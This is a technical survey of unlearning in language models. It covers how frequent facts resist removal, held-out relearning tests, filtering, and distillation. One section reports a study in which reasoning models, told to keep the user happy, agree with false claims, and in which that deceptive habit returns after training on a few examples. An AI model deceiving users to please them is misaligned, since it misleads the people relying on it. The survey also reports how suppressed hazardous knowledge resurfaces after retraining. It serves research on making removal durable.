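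A perfect method would change only how the model treats the first half, so that it matches the standard Hubble model, which never trained on these texts. The researchers tried three methods with many settings: RMU; representation rerouting, which, like RMU, changes the model's internal activity; and SatImp, which weights the tokens in the forget loss. None reached this goal, though SatImp came closest. Each weakened the model's memory of both the target texts and the texts it was supposed to keep, and also made it worse on similar texts that had never been in its training data.

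The retain set in this test was general text from Wikipedia, which might have been too different from the biographies and novels to protect them. Wei and colleagues also tried using the texts they wanted to keep as the retain set. The pattern was much the same, though RMU and representation rerouting did worse. Every target had 256 copies, so the test doesn't show whether texts with fewer copies would be easier to separate.

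A newer method removes the Hubble biographies much more thoroughly. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) observe that the tokens in a memorized text that a model gives the lowest probability are mostly names, dates and other specific information. At these positions, they train the model towards its earlier predictions with the memorized token removed. At all other positions, they train it to keep its predictions unchanged, so the method needs no retain set.

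| Hubble, 8 billion parameters | Overlap with the original biographies (Rouge-L) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.000 | 50.1% |
| Never trained on them | 0.119 | 51.5% |
| SHRED | 0.113 | 51.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.394 | 50.3% |
| SimNPO | 0.835 | 49.9% |
| RMU | 0.850 | 50.9% |

After unlearning, Hu and colleagues' model has almost exactly the same overlap as a model that never trained on the biographies. But for Hubble they measured side effects only with MMLU, which doesn't test whether the model still knows the biographies it was supposed to keep. The earlier methods failed to preserve that knowledge, and the experiments on OLMo-7B showed that MMLU scores can stay level while other abilities suffer.

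### Why frequent knowledge is harder to remove

One explanation is that unlearning has to change the model more. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) studied this with image classifiers in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*. They define how strongly a model has memorized an example as the chance that it gets the example right after training on it, minus the chance that it does so without having trained on it. If the difference is near zero, the model already behaves as if it had never seen the example, so there is nothing to unlearn. Most unlearning methods did worse as the difference grew. However, the images with the largest differences are usually odd or mislabelled, so this result is about memorization in general and not about repetition.

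Gradient ascent also starts more slowly when the model is more confident in the answer. A language model computes a raw score for every token and converts these scores into probabilities. If $p$ is the probability of the correct token, $\ln p$ changes with that token's raw score at a rate of $1-p$. This rate is 0.1 when $p$ is 90 percent and 0.001 when $p$ is 99.9 percent. The initial gradient is therefore a hundred times smaller in the second case, even though the raw score has to fall about three times as far before the probability drops to half. Common optimizers rescale the gradients, which reduces this difference in practice.

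But a larger gap can't fully explain the results for the biographies. If it were the only cause, question answering should have fallen more slowly for the high-count group, but it fell at about the same rate for both groups. The groups differed only when the researchers tested a form that the forget set didn't contain.

This fits a second explanation, that a model can reach a frequent fact in several ways. If it has learned somebody's employer from ten differently worded biographies, training it to forget the answer to one question may block one way to the fact and leave others open. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) argues more generally that current methods often suppress particular sequences of tokens instead of the fact they express, though a fact such as a birth year can appear in many kinds of sentence.

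The third explanation is that a model can infer a well-known fact from many other facts. To make a model unable to say that Paris is the capital of France, developers might also have to remove its knowledge of where the French parliament meets, where foreign ambassadors to France live and what the French president's palace is near. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that such related facts can let a model infer a fact that seems to be gone, even when the model isn't very confident of the related facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) therefore scores unlearning by the chains of supporting facts that remain. A chain is only as reliable as its weakest fact, so removing one fact from each chain is enough, but a well-known fact has a great many chains.

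*ShadowBench* (2026), the most direct test of this explanation with popular and obscure subjects, gave mixed results. It used NPO to unlearn popular and obscure figures in technology, sports and entertainment from a model with 8 billion parameters, then tested for leftover associations. Obscure figures leaked less than popular ones in sports (60 versus 79 percent accuracy), but more in technology (90 versus 65 percent) and entertainment (63 versus 37 percent). Popularity is only a rough substitute for a count of appearances in the training data, but these results suggest that obscure knowledge isn't always easy to unlearn.

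The several-routes explanation has the strongest evidence of the three, because that evidence comes from an experiment that controlled the counts. All three may well apply at once, since a fact with more mentions usually also has a higher probability, more wordings and more links.

### What the comparisons leave open

The same overlap makes it hard to say how much of the effect is due to the count itself. In the biography experiment, the high-count people had ten times as many exposures, and their biographies were also worded in more ways. Ten identical copies might have been easier to unlearn. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) argues more generally that the way training data presents knowledge may affect how hard that knowledge is to remove. An experiment that varied the number of copies and the number of wordings separately would distinguish the two effects, and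 the Hubble models trained on paraphrases would be a good place to start.

The real facts differ in even more ways. China and its capital are mentioned more often than Kiribati and its capital, but they also appear in more languages, on more topics and in more of the questions used in post-training. The choice of the middle third of the capitals as the retain set may also matter. Its median is about 202,000 co-occurrences, which is 41 times the low-count median but only a ninth of the high-count median. If models store facts of similar frequency in similar ways, the retain set would have protected the high-count capitals more. Zhao and colleagues found that unlearning images is harder when the model represents the forget and retain sets similarly, but nobody has tested whether similar frequency makes representations similar.

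Most studies that unlearn invented facts first teach them to the model in a short round of fine-tuning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that models that process both images and text lost such facts much faster than facts from pretraining, with identical NPO settings. Results on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how well a method would unlearn a fact mentioned 50 times across pretraining. For this reason, *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) uses real but less prominent subjects, such as the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, which a model learns in pretraining but which have fewer links to the rest of the corpus than Harry Potter does.

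### Choosing the targets

Before choosing a forget set, a developer needs to decide whether to remove a document, a passage or a fact. These choices have very different consequences when a fact is frequent. If a thousand articles state where a politician was born and one publisher withdraws its article, a model retrained without that article could still give the birthplace. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) confirmed this with Wikipedia. After retraining without one article, the model retained facts that also appeared in other articles and lost those unique to the missing one. Gradient ascent and NPO, by contrast, damaged shared and unique facts at about the same rate. To remove the influence of one document, it is therefore best to target only the facts that occurrence counts show are unique to it.

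To remove a passage, the forget set has to cover more than the original source. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) searched a mid-training corpus for the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up". They found matching text in at least 147 documents, and five-word runs from these matches covered 94 percent of the song. For songs like this one, the sources include program code, a news report about a flash mob and a restaurant review. Near-duplicates cause a similar problem in filtering, and *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) also warns that a target's influence can survive through similar examples.

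But a larger forget set found by search is not necessarily better. Jha and colleagues tried to make six models forget 50 songs and books each. They counted a 100-character passage as extractable if the model had at least a one in 1,000 chance of producing it exactly from the preceding 100 characters. With a forget set from a keyword search and the unlearning method SimNPO, the number of extractable passages fell by an average of 21 percent for the target works and 23 percent for works the models were supposed to keep. The reduction for target works ranged from 1 to 43 percent across models. Putting the test passages themselves in the forget set left almost none of them extractable, but it also suppressed much of the other text and made some models worse in general.

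The models in the search-based test answered questions about the content of the works almost as well as before, losing one percentage point on average. That is desirable for a copyright request but would be a failure for a privacy request. A forget set meant to remove a fact should therefore include questions, statements and indirect mentions in many wordings. The matches found when counting the fact can supply these. The retain set should contain closely related facts, such as the capitals of other Caribbean islands if the target is Oranjestad, because unlearning is most likely to damage those.

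### Choosing the effort

No published method seems to take repetition counts as input, although Krishnan and colleagues called for methods that take the training data into account. Several methods instead adapt to how hard the data is to unlearn. Zhao and colleagues split a forget set into groups of similar difficulty and unlearned each separately, which improved several existing methods for image classifiers. *CUFG* (2025) uses the model's confidence to order the targets from easy to hard. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) proposes a difficulty score computed from the model's internal workings before any unlearning, so that developers can put more effort into the harder targets. In *Position* (2024), Rizwan, Sarvmaili and colleagues had found no proven measure that could predict difficulty in advance for image classifiers.

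*Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (2026) has the model revise its answer until it no longer reveals the forbidden fact, without changing the model's parameters. The number of rounds therefore adapts automatically to each question. In the paper's examples, it took 21 rounds for the publication date of *Harry Potter* and two or three for questions the paper calls less popular. These are only a few examples, and one of the "less popular" questions was about J. K. Rowling's first novel, which is also well known.

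A developer with counts can still use them to group the targets. The boundaries in this table are a rough judgement for models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, based on the experiments so far:

| Mentions of the fact | First step | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 10 | Check whether the model knows it at all | Often unnecessary; otherwise few steps, with frequent checks for overshooting |
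| Tens to thousands | Collect the different wordings | The most promising range; more steps for higher counts |
| Hundreds of thousands or more | Ask whether removing it would achieve anything | Likely to stop the model from stating the fact but not from recognising it |

Each frequency group should have its own number of unlearning steps. If a forget set contains 99 rare facts and one very common one, enough steps to unlearn the common fact will push the model's probabilities for the other 99 far below those of a model never trained on them. A fact's count in the training data gives only a first guess at the number of steps it needs, since the model's probability for the answer shows more directly how far it has to fall.

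Knowing when to stop unlearning is harder, because there is usually no model trained without the data to compare against. Baluta and colleagues suggest using similar texts that were never in the training data. For a rare address, these could be invented addresses in the same format, and unlearning should stop when the model gives the real address about the same probability as the invented ones. For facts, the same check should use several forms, including sentence completion and true-or-false questions with both right and wrong answers. If a common fact passes in one form but fails in another, adding the failed form to the forget set makes more sense than running more unlearning steps on the form that passed.

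## Testing whether removed knowledge stays gone

After unlearning, a model can fail every question about a fact and still contain it. A little more training, sometimes on unrelated text, may bring the answers back. This matters most for models whose parameters are public, because anyone can train them further. But a company that adapts a model to its own documents could also undo the unlearning by accident. Developers therefore have to test the model after further training as well as before.

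### Why the test needs held-out facts

The simplest relearning test is to train the unlearned model on the forget set again and count the steps until it gives the correct answers again. But a model that had never trained on those facts would also learn them this way, so relearning doesn't prove that the unlearned model still contained them.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by splitting the facts. They applied unlearning to all of them, then retrained the model on one part and tested it on the rest.

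Suppose a model knows the closing times of 500 invented bridges, each drawn at random from four possible times. The developer unlearns all 500, retrains the model on 400 and asks about the other 100. The 400 closing times contain no information about the other 100, so if the model does better than chance on those, the knowledge must have been in its parameters already. These invented scores show the possible outcomes after retraining:

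| Model | The 400 bridges used for retraining | The 100 held-out bridges |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on any of them | 95% | 25% |
| Unlearned, and the facts are gone | 95% | 25% |
| Unlearned, but the facts are only hidden | 95% | 80% |

Only the last column shows whether facts are hidden or missing. Unlearning often makes one broad change, such as disrupting the model's activity on any text about bridge closures. Retraining on 400 bridges can reverse that change for all of them, which brings back the facts about the other 100.

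Deeb and Roger define removal in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If $Y$ is the answer to a question, $\theta$ the trained parameters and $U(\theta)$ the parameters after unlearning, the fact is gone when

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

If a model had perfectly unlearned whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, nobody could work out from its parameters which year it had originally learned. A practical way to estimate how much information remains is to retrain the model on some of the removed facts and measure its accuracy on the others. High accuracy shows that the information was still there. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that it was removed, because a method that hid each fact separately could leave the held-out ones hidden even after retraining.

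The facts used for retraining must also be independent of the facts held out for testing. Questions about a real hazardous subject often share background knowledge, so retraining a model on some of them can help it answer others. Retraining a model that was never exposed to the subject can test for this problem, since its score on the held-out questions should stay the same if the facts are independent.

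### The steps of a sound test

1. Split the forget set at random into facts for retraining and held-out facts, and unlearn both.
2. Ask about the held-out facts in several forms, and compare the answers with those of a model that never trained on the facts.
3. Measure the loss on ordinary text and the accuracy on neighbouring subjects, to make sure that the model still works.
4. Retrain the unlearned, original and never-exposed models on the first group of facts for the same number of steps.
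5. Score the held-out facts throughout the retraining and report the highest score, because recovery can peak early and then decline.

For a large model, there is usually no version trained without the removed facts, so the developer may have to compare those facts with invented ones in the same format.

### What came back in 2024

Deeb and Roger tested Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the years of twentieth-century events, on hazardous knowledge and on the MMLU exam. They divided each set into five groups of 157 questions, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. For MMLU, the groups were different subject areas. They used plain text to unlearn the facts but multiple-choice questions to retrain and test the model, so that a change affecting only one format wouldn't count as removal.

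The three main unlearning methods were gradient ascent with a retain loss, training on wrong answers, and RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activity on the target texts. The researchers limited the strength of each so that accuracy on the retain set fell by at most 5 percent. They then calculated

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

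For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method. This ratio slightly overstates recovery, because guessing alone gives a score well above zero. If the original model scores 65 percent on questions with four options, guessing scores 25 percent, which is a recovery rate of 38 percent. A recovery rate of 88 percent then means an accuracy of 57 percent, which is still about four fifths of the original model's advantage over guessing.

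They also taught the model random birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning to those facts. They concluded from the comparison that tests with newly taught facts may make unlearning look more durable than it is for facts from pretraining.

### Newer methods that change internal activity

In 2026, models could still recover nearly all the knowledge that RMU had removed, but some newer methods were much better at preventing this. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues) reports the same kind of test on Llama 3.1 8B. Before unlearning, the model scored 57.6 percent on questions about hazardous cybersecurity and 64.0 percent on those about hazardous biology.

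| Method | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, retrained | Biology, unlearned | Biology, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

MLP Breaking trains parts of the model to produce outputs unrelated to their earlier ones on the same text. CIR and MCU both steer unlearning away from directions of internal activity that many texts share. CIR, an earlier method, removes these directions from each gradient step, while MCU, the researchers' own method, removes them from the loss.

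To explain why this helps, they looked at the directions in which the model's internal activity varies most from one text to another. A few directions account for most of the variation. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes the model's activity along these, and retraining on other texts about the same subject often reversed more than 90 percent of that change. In their simplified theory, the fraction of the change along direction $k$ that $T$ retraining steps reverse is about

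$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. By the time retraining has reversed 90 percent of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 2 percent along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

A control experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers kept unlearning away from the same number of randomly chosen directions, cybersecurity accuracy returned to 37.6 percent, about the same as without MCU. But MCU did little without CIR. With RMU and MCU alone, accuracy returned to 53.9 percent.

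The final score is more informative than the size of the rise. MLP Breaking with CIR lowered cybersecurity accuracy below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so part of the later rise only brought the model back to chance. The best method ended nearly 7 points above chance. Without a comparison model that never saw the material, it is hard to say how much of that margin is leftover knowledge and how much comes from clues in the answer options.

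### Damage that looks like durability

A model that unlearning has broken can't recover much either. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the same small budget and found three patterns:

| Effect of unlearning | Accuracy regained on hazardous questions |
|---|---|
| Almost no change to the model | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
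| Large change on hazardous text, little on general text | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Large change on all text | 0 to 1.2 points |

RMU regained 27 points, while gradient ascent regained hardly any. By this number alone, gradient ascent would look almost perfect, but so would the three methods in the first row, which removed nothing. A relearning result therefore means little unless the model first lost the knowledge and still works on other tasks.

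The researchers sorted the models by how much unlearning had changed the gradients of the loss on hazardous, related and general text. Measuring perplexity on Wikipedia text would have been a much simpler way to identify the same damaged models, since perplexity hardly changed with RMU but rose about a thousandfold with gradient ascent.

The distance a model's parameters move during unlearning is also a poor guide to whether the knowledge will stay gone, although earlier work suggested that knowledge is harder to recover from a model that has moved further. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distance Is Not Enough* that random noise also moves the parameters far, but wrecks the model. In 24 working models unlearned by existing methods, they found that distance was almost unrelated to how much knowledge came back, with a rank correlation of −0.10. The correlation was −0.74 for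 a measure of whether the changes had fallen on parameters that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

Their experiments also included a never-exposed model, which makes the results much easier to interpret. They used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, and measured how much of the original answers each model could reproduce, on a scale from 0 to 1. For models with 3 billion parameters, the scores before and after further training on a mixture of forget-set and retain-set text were:

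| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forgotten authors | 0.064 | 0.082 |
| Unlearned with RMU | 0.054 | 0.755 |
| Unlearned by deleting selected parameters | 0.068 | 0.147 |

Before the extra training, the RMU model reproduced less than the never-exposed model, so someone testing only its answers would have concluded that the unlearning was complete. The extra training included the forgotten texts, but the never-exposed model gained only 0.018 from it. Nearly all of the RMU model's recovery must therefore come from knowledge it had kept.

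Deleting parameters, the researchers' own method, was much more durable. It also lowered the model's general usefulness score to 0.50, compared with 0.66 for the model that was never exposed, so some of the durability may again come from damage to the model.

### Harmless text that brings facts back

Further training can revive facts even if it never mentions them. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that the form of the text can matter more than its topic. They unlearned ten of TOFU's invented authors and then asked for each author's full name, given details such as the place and date of birth. Before asking, they trained the model further on one of two kinds of text:

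- **Same topic:** other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born. These contain the authors' names.
- **Same form:** questions that ask for the full names of other authors.

Text in the same form contains none of the forgotten names, but it restored them far better than text on the same topic did. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-form text restored names within a few steps, while the same-topic text restored nothing.

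The answers all begin with a stock phrase like "The full name of the author is". Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning had suppressed this phrase much more than the names. Training on the same phrase with other names restored the phrase, and the forgotten names came back too. When they reworded the questions in the forget set in many ways before unlearning, no names came back after 50 unlearning steps. Forgetting also took fewer steps, so the model retained more information about the other authors. This is another reason to include many wordings in a forget set.

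In an earlier benchmark, retraining on text about the removed topic revived the most knowledge. But the larger datasets also got more training steps, and the benchmark scored each model at only one point in the retraining. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps and used the highest score from each retraining run, most of the difference disappeared. Even retraining on "Lorem ipsum" filler text revived about as much Harry Potter trivia as retraining on text about Harry Potter.

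The effect of form may be weaker for most real facts, because TOFU's questions follow rigid templates and the model learned the facts in fine-tuning. Even so, a company can't assume that training an unlearned model on its data is safe just because the data is unrelated to what was removed.

### A deceptive habit that returned

Unlearning a tendency can be just as shallow. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) studied two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. When instructed to keep the user happy, these models often agree with a false claim that they would otherwise correct. They trained the models to give the same answer with that instruction as without it.

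In one model, QwQ-32B, unlearning reduced the rate of deceptive answers from 71 to 1 percent. Training on ten examples of deceptive answers brought it back to 65 percent, and 25 examples raised it to 86 percent, higher than before unlearning. In the other model, unlearning reduced the rate from 63 to 5 percent, and ten examples raised it to 83 percent.

Tang and Khanna measured these rates on questions they hadn't used for unlearning or retraining. With a habit, held-out questions can't show whether the model recovered it or learned it anew, because ten examples of giving in can teach a model to give in generally. They therefore trained the original models on the same ten examples. These models began to give in on only 44 and 31 percent of the questions where they had previously resisted, which suggests the unlearned models had kept much of the habit. But the comparison may exaggerate how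 much they kept, because the questions on which a model resists pressure are probably the ones where its behaviour is hardest to change.

Harmless training didn't bring the habit back. After 100 steps on honest answers to related questions, the rates were still only 2 and 6 percent. The researchers also made a hardened version by simulating the retraining during unlearning. It withstood retraining on ten examples, with rates of 4 and 11 percent, but failed at 25 in QwQ-32B. Hardening also made the models attend less to their instructions. QwQ-32B's reasoning mentioned the user in 7 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent after the same unlearning without hardening and nearly all cases in the original model.

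### Filtering and unlearning under further training

If a filter removed a subject before training, the model should have little hidden knowledge to revive. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training their filtered models of 6.9 billion parameters on two passes through the collection of hazardous biology papers, a total of 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted relearning the material throughout. Models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles internal activity on hazardous text, failed more than ten times sooner.

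The papers contain the unwanted knowledge, so this experiment measures new learning as well as recovery. To separate the two, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they trained the same models on WikiText, a collection of general Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. The articles could hardly have taught the models specialist biology, so the circuit-breaking models must have had that knowledge all along.

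Filtering had limits too. None of the models, including those with both protections, resisted further training combined with a prompt containing the relevant passage. Directly manipulating the filtered models' internal activity also raised their scores on the multiple-choice version of the test, but not on the completion version. The researchers suspect that the manipulation triggered general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

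Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU by training models on medical articles until their loss on such text matched that of an unfiltered model. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered versions needed more text than the RMU version by these factors:

| Filtering method | Text needed, compared with RMU |
|---|---|
| Removing whole documents | 1.5 times as much |
| Keeping medical tokens as context but not training on them | 3 times as much |
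| Removing medical tokens | 13 times as much |

Before this training, the RMU model had a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, so it seemed to have the least medical knowledge. But its loss dropped steeply almost immediately, while the filtered models' loss fell gradually. With every method, larger models needed less medical text relative to their pretraining compute, but this relative amount fell fastest for RMU.

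The factor of 1.5 for document filtering is much smaller than the tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found. Part of the difference probably comes from O'Brien and colleagues' stricter filters, since Rathi and Radford chose the threshold that best balanced missing medical text against removing harmless text. Medicine is also a much broader subject than biological weapons, so more of it remains in documents about other things. Finally, Rathi and Radford measured loss on medical articles, which a model can lower partly by learning their style and vocabulary, while O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of specific facts. Developers therefore shouldn't expect a tenfold advantage from every document filter.

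### Training a fresh model on an unlearned one

Distillation trains one model, the student, to give the same probabilities as another, the teacher. It may remove knowledge that unlearning only hides, because a student that starts from random parameters can't learn knowledge that doesn't affect the teacher's output.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first tested whether matching outputs is enough to remove knowledge. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English one until their outputs were nearly identical, even on Korean text, which is about the best that unlearning based on outputs could achieve. But when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A randomly initialized model that had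 been trained to imitate the same English model learned Korean about as slowly as the English model itself.

The same approach worked with imperfect teachers. The researchers used three ordinary unlearning methods to suppress Korean in one model, and multiplication and division in another, then distilled each unlearned model into a fresh student. All the students relearned more slowly than their teachers, some nearly as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The weakest result came from an RMU teacher that could still do 6.8 percent of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3 percent for the best teacher. So a student may learn whatever knowledge still appears in its teacher's outputs. This could be a particular problem for frequent facts, which unlearning often suppresses in only some forms.

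The main drawback is the cost, because distillation into a fresh model is almost a new training run. Lee and colleagues reduced the cost by starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its scale. A larger $\alpha$ erases more of the old parameters, which makes relearning slower but requires more distillation to repair the model. At its strongest setting, this method was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 percent as much computing power. It also needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data, whereas a filter has to classify all of it.

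Sixty percent is still a lot for a developer whose pretraining run takes months. But many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and unlearning the large model first would add little to the cost. It is less certain that the method works for individual facts in large models, because Korean made up half of the small model's training data and the relearning tests lasted only 500 steps. The researchers do report that distillation also made unlearning hazardous knowledge more durable.

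### Whether frequent knowledge returns faster

No published experiment seems to directly compare how fast frequent and rare facts return after unlearning. It is reasonable to expect frequent facts to return sooner, because Krishnan and colleagues found that more of a frequent fact survives unlearning, which gives retraining more to build on. But they didn't retrain their models afterwards.

Comparing how quickly well-known and obscure facts return wouldn't settle the question, because models also learn new information about well-known subjects more easily. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) further trained several models on text with updated facts. The best predictor of whether a model learned an update was how often the update's subject had appeared in pretraining. Models briefly learned updates about frequent subjects and then lost them, but they learned hardly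 anything about rare ones. So if facts about China returned faster than facts about Kiribati, the model could be learning them anew rather than recovering removed knowledge.

The biographies that Krishnan and colleagues used would be a good basis for a proper experiment:

1. Invent several thousand people with randomly chosen details. Assign them at random to 0, 100 or 1,000 exposures, using identical copies for half of each exposed group and varied wordings for the other half.
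2. Train a model, then unlearn each exposed group until the model does no better on it than on the people with 0 exposures, in several forms of question.
3. Retrain separate copies of the model on half of the people in each group, and score the other half throughout.
4. Repeat the retraining with a model that never trained on any of these people.

Retraining can't teach the model anything about the held-out people because their details are random, however easily the model learns about frequent subjects. The experiment would need about 400 held-out people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 10-point difference in accuracy.

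The second step matters because the same amount of unlearning would leave the groups at different starting points. If facts about people with 1,000 exposures still returned faster from the same starting point, then frequent facts would leave a stronger trace in the model, one that ordinary questions can't detect. If facts returned at the same speed in all groups, a developer could compensate for a high count just by unlearning for longer. Until someone runs such an experiment, it makes sense to report relearning results separately for frequent and rare facts, since an average over mostly rare facts could hide the return of a few common ones.

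## Predicting which rare behaviours survive training

Removing a habit from a trained model is difficult, so it would help to know in advance which habits a model will pick up. A developer who wants to predict a rare behaviour can ask four questions:

1. How many training texts show the behaviour, or something close enough to teach it?
2. Does that number pass the learning threshold?
3. What do the other texts about the same kind of situation show people or AI systems doing?
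4. Does post-training include such situations, and does it reward the behaviour or discourage it?

There is a theory for the first two questions, but only experimental evidence for the last two. The result of one of the largest experiments was the opposite of what one would predict by counting occurrences in the training data.

### Learning in order of frequency

The theory that models learn patterns in order of frequency goes back to *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The paper offers an explanation for why average loss falls smoothly as models and corpora grow, even though some abilities appear suddenly. It proposes that knowledge comes in pieces called quanta, such as a fact or the rule for continuing a numbered list. A model either has a quantum or doesn't, and under this theory it learns the most frequently useful ones first. If those frequencies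 follow a power law, thousands of small drops in loss add up to a smooth curve.

They tested this on 500 artificial puzzles, some of which came up much more often than others. In each, a small network had to work out whether three particular positions in a string of 100 bits contained an odd or an even number of ones. The networks learned the puzzles roughly in order of frequency, starting with the most common. Each puzzle had a rough threshold of data below which the networks failed and above which they succeeded.

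Language models fit the theory less well. When Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on single tokens across Pythia models of increasing size, it usually fell in several stages instead of all at once. They suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta, but they also say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything comes in discrete pieces. The theory also simplifies by treating quanta as independent, although a model can hardly learn to check a timetable for road closures before it can read one.

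If the theory is right, researchers should be able to forecast whether a model will have an ability by estimating how often that ability would help it predict the training text.

### The chance of enough appearances

Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, add an explicit threshold: a model learns a pattern only if it appears at least $m$ times. Suppose that a corpus consists of $D$ texts drawn independently, and each has a probability $p$ of showing the pattern. The expected count is $\lambda = Dp$. The actual count $X$ follows a binomial distribution, and for a rare pattern the chance of at least $m$ appearances is

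$$P(X \ge m) = 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{m-1}\binom{D}{j}p^j(1-p)^{D-j} \approx 1 - e^{-\lambda}\sum_{j=0}^{m-1}\frac{\lambda^j}{j!}$$

For example, suppose a developer searches 250 million documents and finds 10 in which a dispatcher checks for road closures without being asked. The next model will train on 1 billion documents of the same kind, so the expected count is 40. If the threshold is 30, the formula gives these chances:

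| Expected count | Chance of at least 30 appearances |
|---|---|
| 10 | Practically zero |
| 20 | 2% |
| 30 | 52% |
| 40 | 96% |
| 50 | 99.9% |

The 96 percent figure treats the 10 documents as an exact measure of how common the behaviour is. With a sample that small, the expected count could range from 19 to 74 (at 95 percent confidence), and the chance from 1 percent to nearly 100. The formula also assumes that the texts are independent. If all 10 come from one haulage forum, the outcome depends mostly on whether the new corpus includes that forum.

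To find out how many patterns a model learns in total, Zou and colleagues rank them from most to least frequent and assume a power law, $p_k = k^{-\alpha}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The last pattern the model learns, at rank $k_\star$, is the one whose expected count is about $m$. Setting $D\,k_\star^{-\alpha}/Z = m$ gives the frontier:

$$k_\star \approx \left(\frac{D}{Zm}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

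With $\alpha = 1.5$, $Z$ is about 2.61, so a corpus of 1 billion texts and a threshold of 30 put the frontier at about 55,000 patterns. Using ten times as many texts raises it to about 250,000, while keeping 1 billion texts and raising the threshold to 300 lowers it to about 12,000. The frontier is a band, because with a threshold of 30, patterns with expected counts between about 22 and 40 may or may not survive training. The band's relative width doesn't depend on the size of the corpus.

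Zou and colleagues show that the part of the loss that more data can remove shrinks as $D^{-(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$ for any threshold $m$. A developer therefore can't work out $m$ from the slope of the loss curve.

In their experiments, the measured slopes were close to the predicted ones, for example 0.34 instead of 0.33 for $\alpha = 1.5$. But the task was to copy 1,000 tokens, and they chose it so that learning one token would not help with another. The result confirms the mathematics for independent patterns but provides little evidence about language.

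It is also unclear whether one threshold can apply to all patterns. Michaud and colleagues assume that, in a single pass over the data, a pattern ten times as rare takes ten times as many steps to learn, so the number of exposures needed stays the same. Zou and colleagues' analysis of training steps instead predicts about a hundred times as many steps, and therefore ten times as many exposures, and their copying task supports this. Evidence from language models is mixed. A near-constant number of planted documents was enough for models of very different sizes, but models learned almost nothing from biographies that made up less than a critical share of the data.

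### Why a behaviour is harder to count than a fact

A model can learn that Oranjestad is the capital of Aruba only from texts about Oranjestad, but it could learn to check for closures also from texts in which people check tide tables, train times or the label on a medicine bottle. The number of texts that teach a behaviour therefore depends on how far the model generalizes, which nobody knows before training.

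Models sometimes generalize far beyond the subject of their training documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a few thousand documents that associate AI assistants with concern for animals. The model also showed more compassion for humans than a model trained on documents about urban density. The animal documents never mentioned compassion for humans, so a search for texts on that subject would have found none of them.

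Models can also generalize less than a developer might expect. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added about 880 million tokens of fiction to one model's training data, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The stories improved the model's answers about high-stakes decisions much less than documents describing how an AI system handles such decisions did. The researchers suggest that most of a story's words describe plot and scenery, and that a model of this size may be unable to generalize from everyday fiction to high-stakes decisions. Counting all texts about well-behaved AI together would therefore have been misleading.

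Even texts of the same kind can differ in effect. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) examines which individual examples make a model misbehave broadly, and its title indicates that some have more influence than others.

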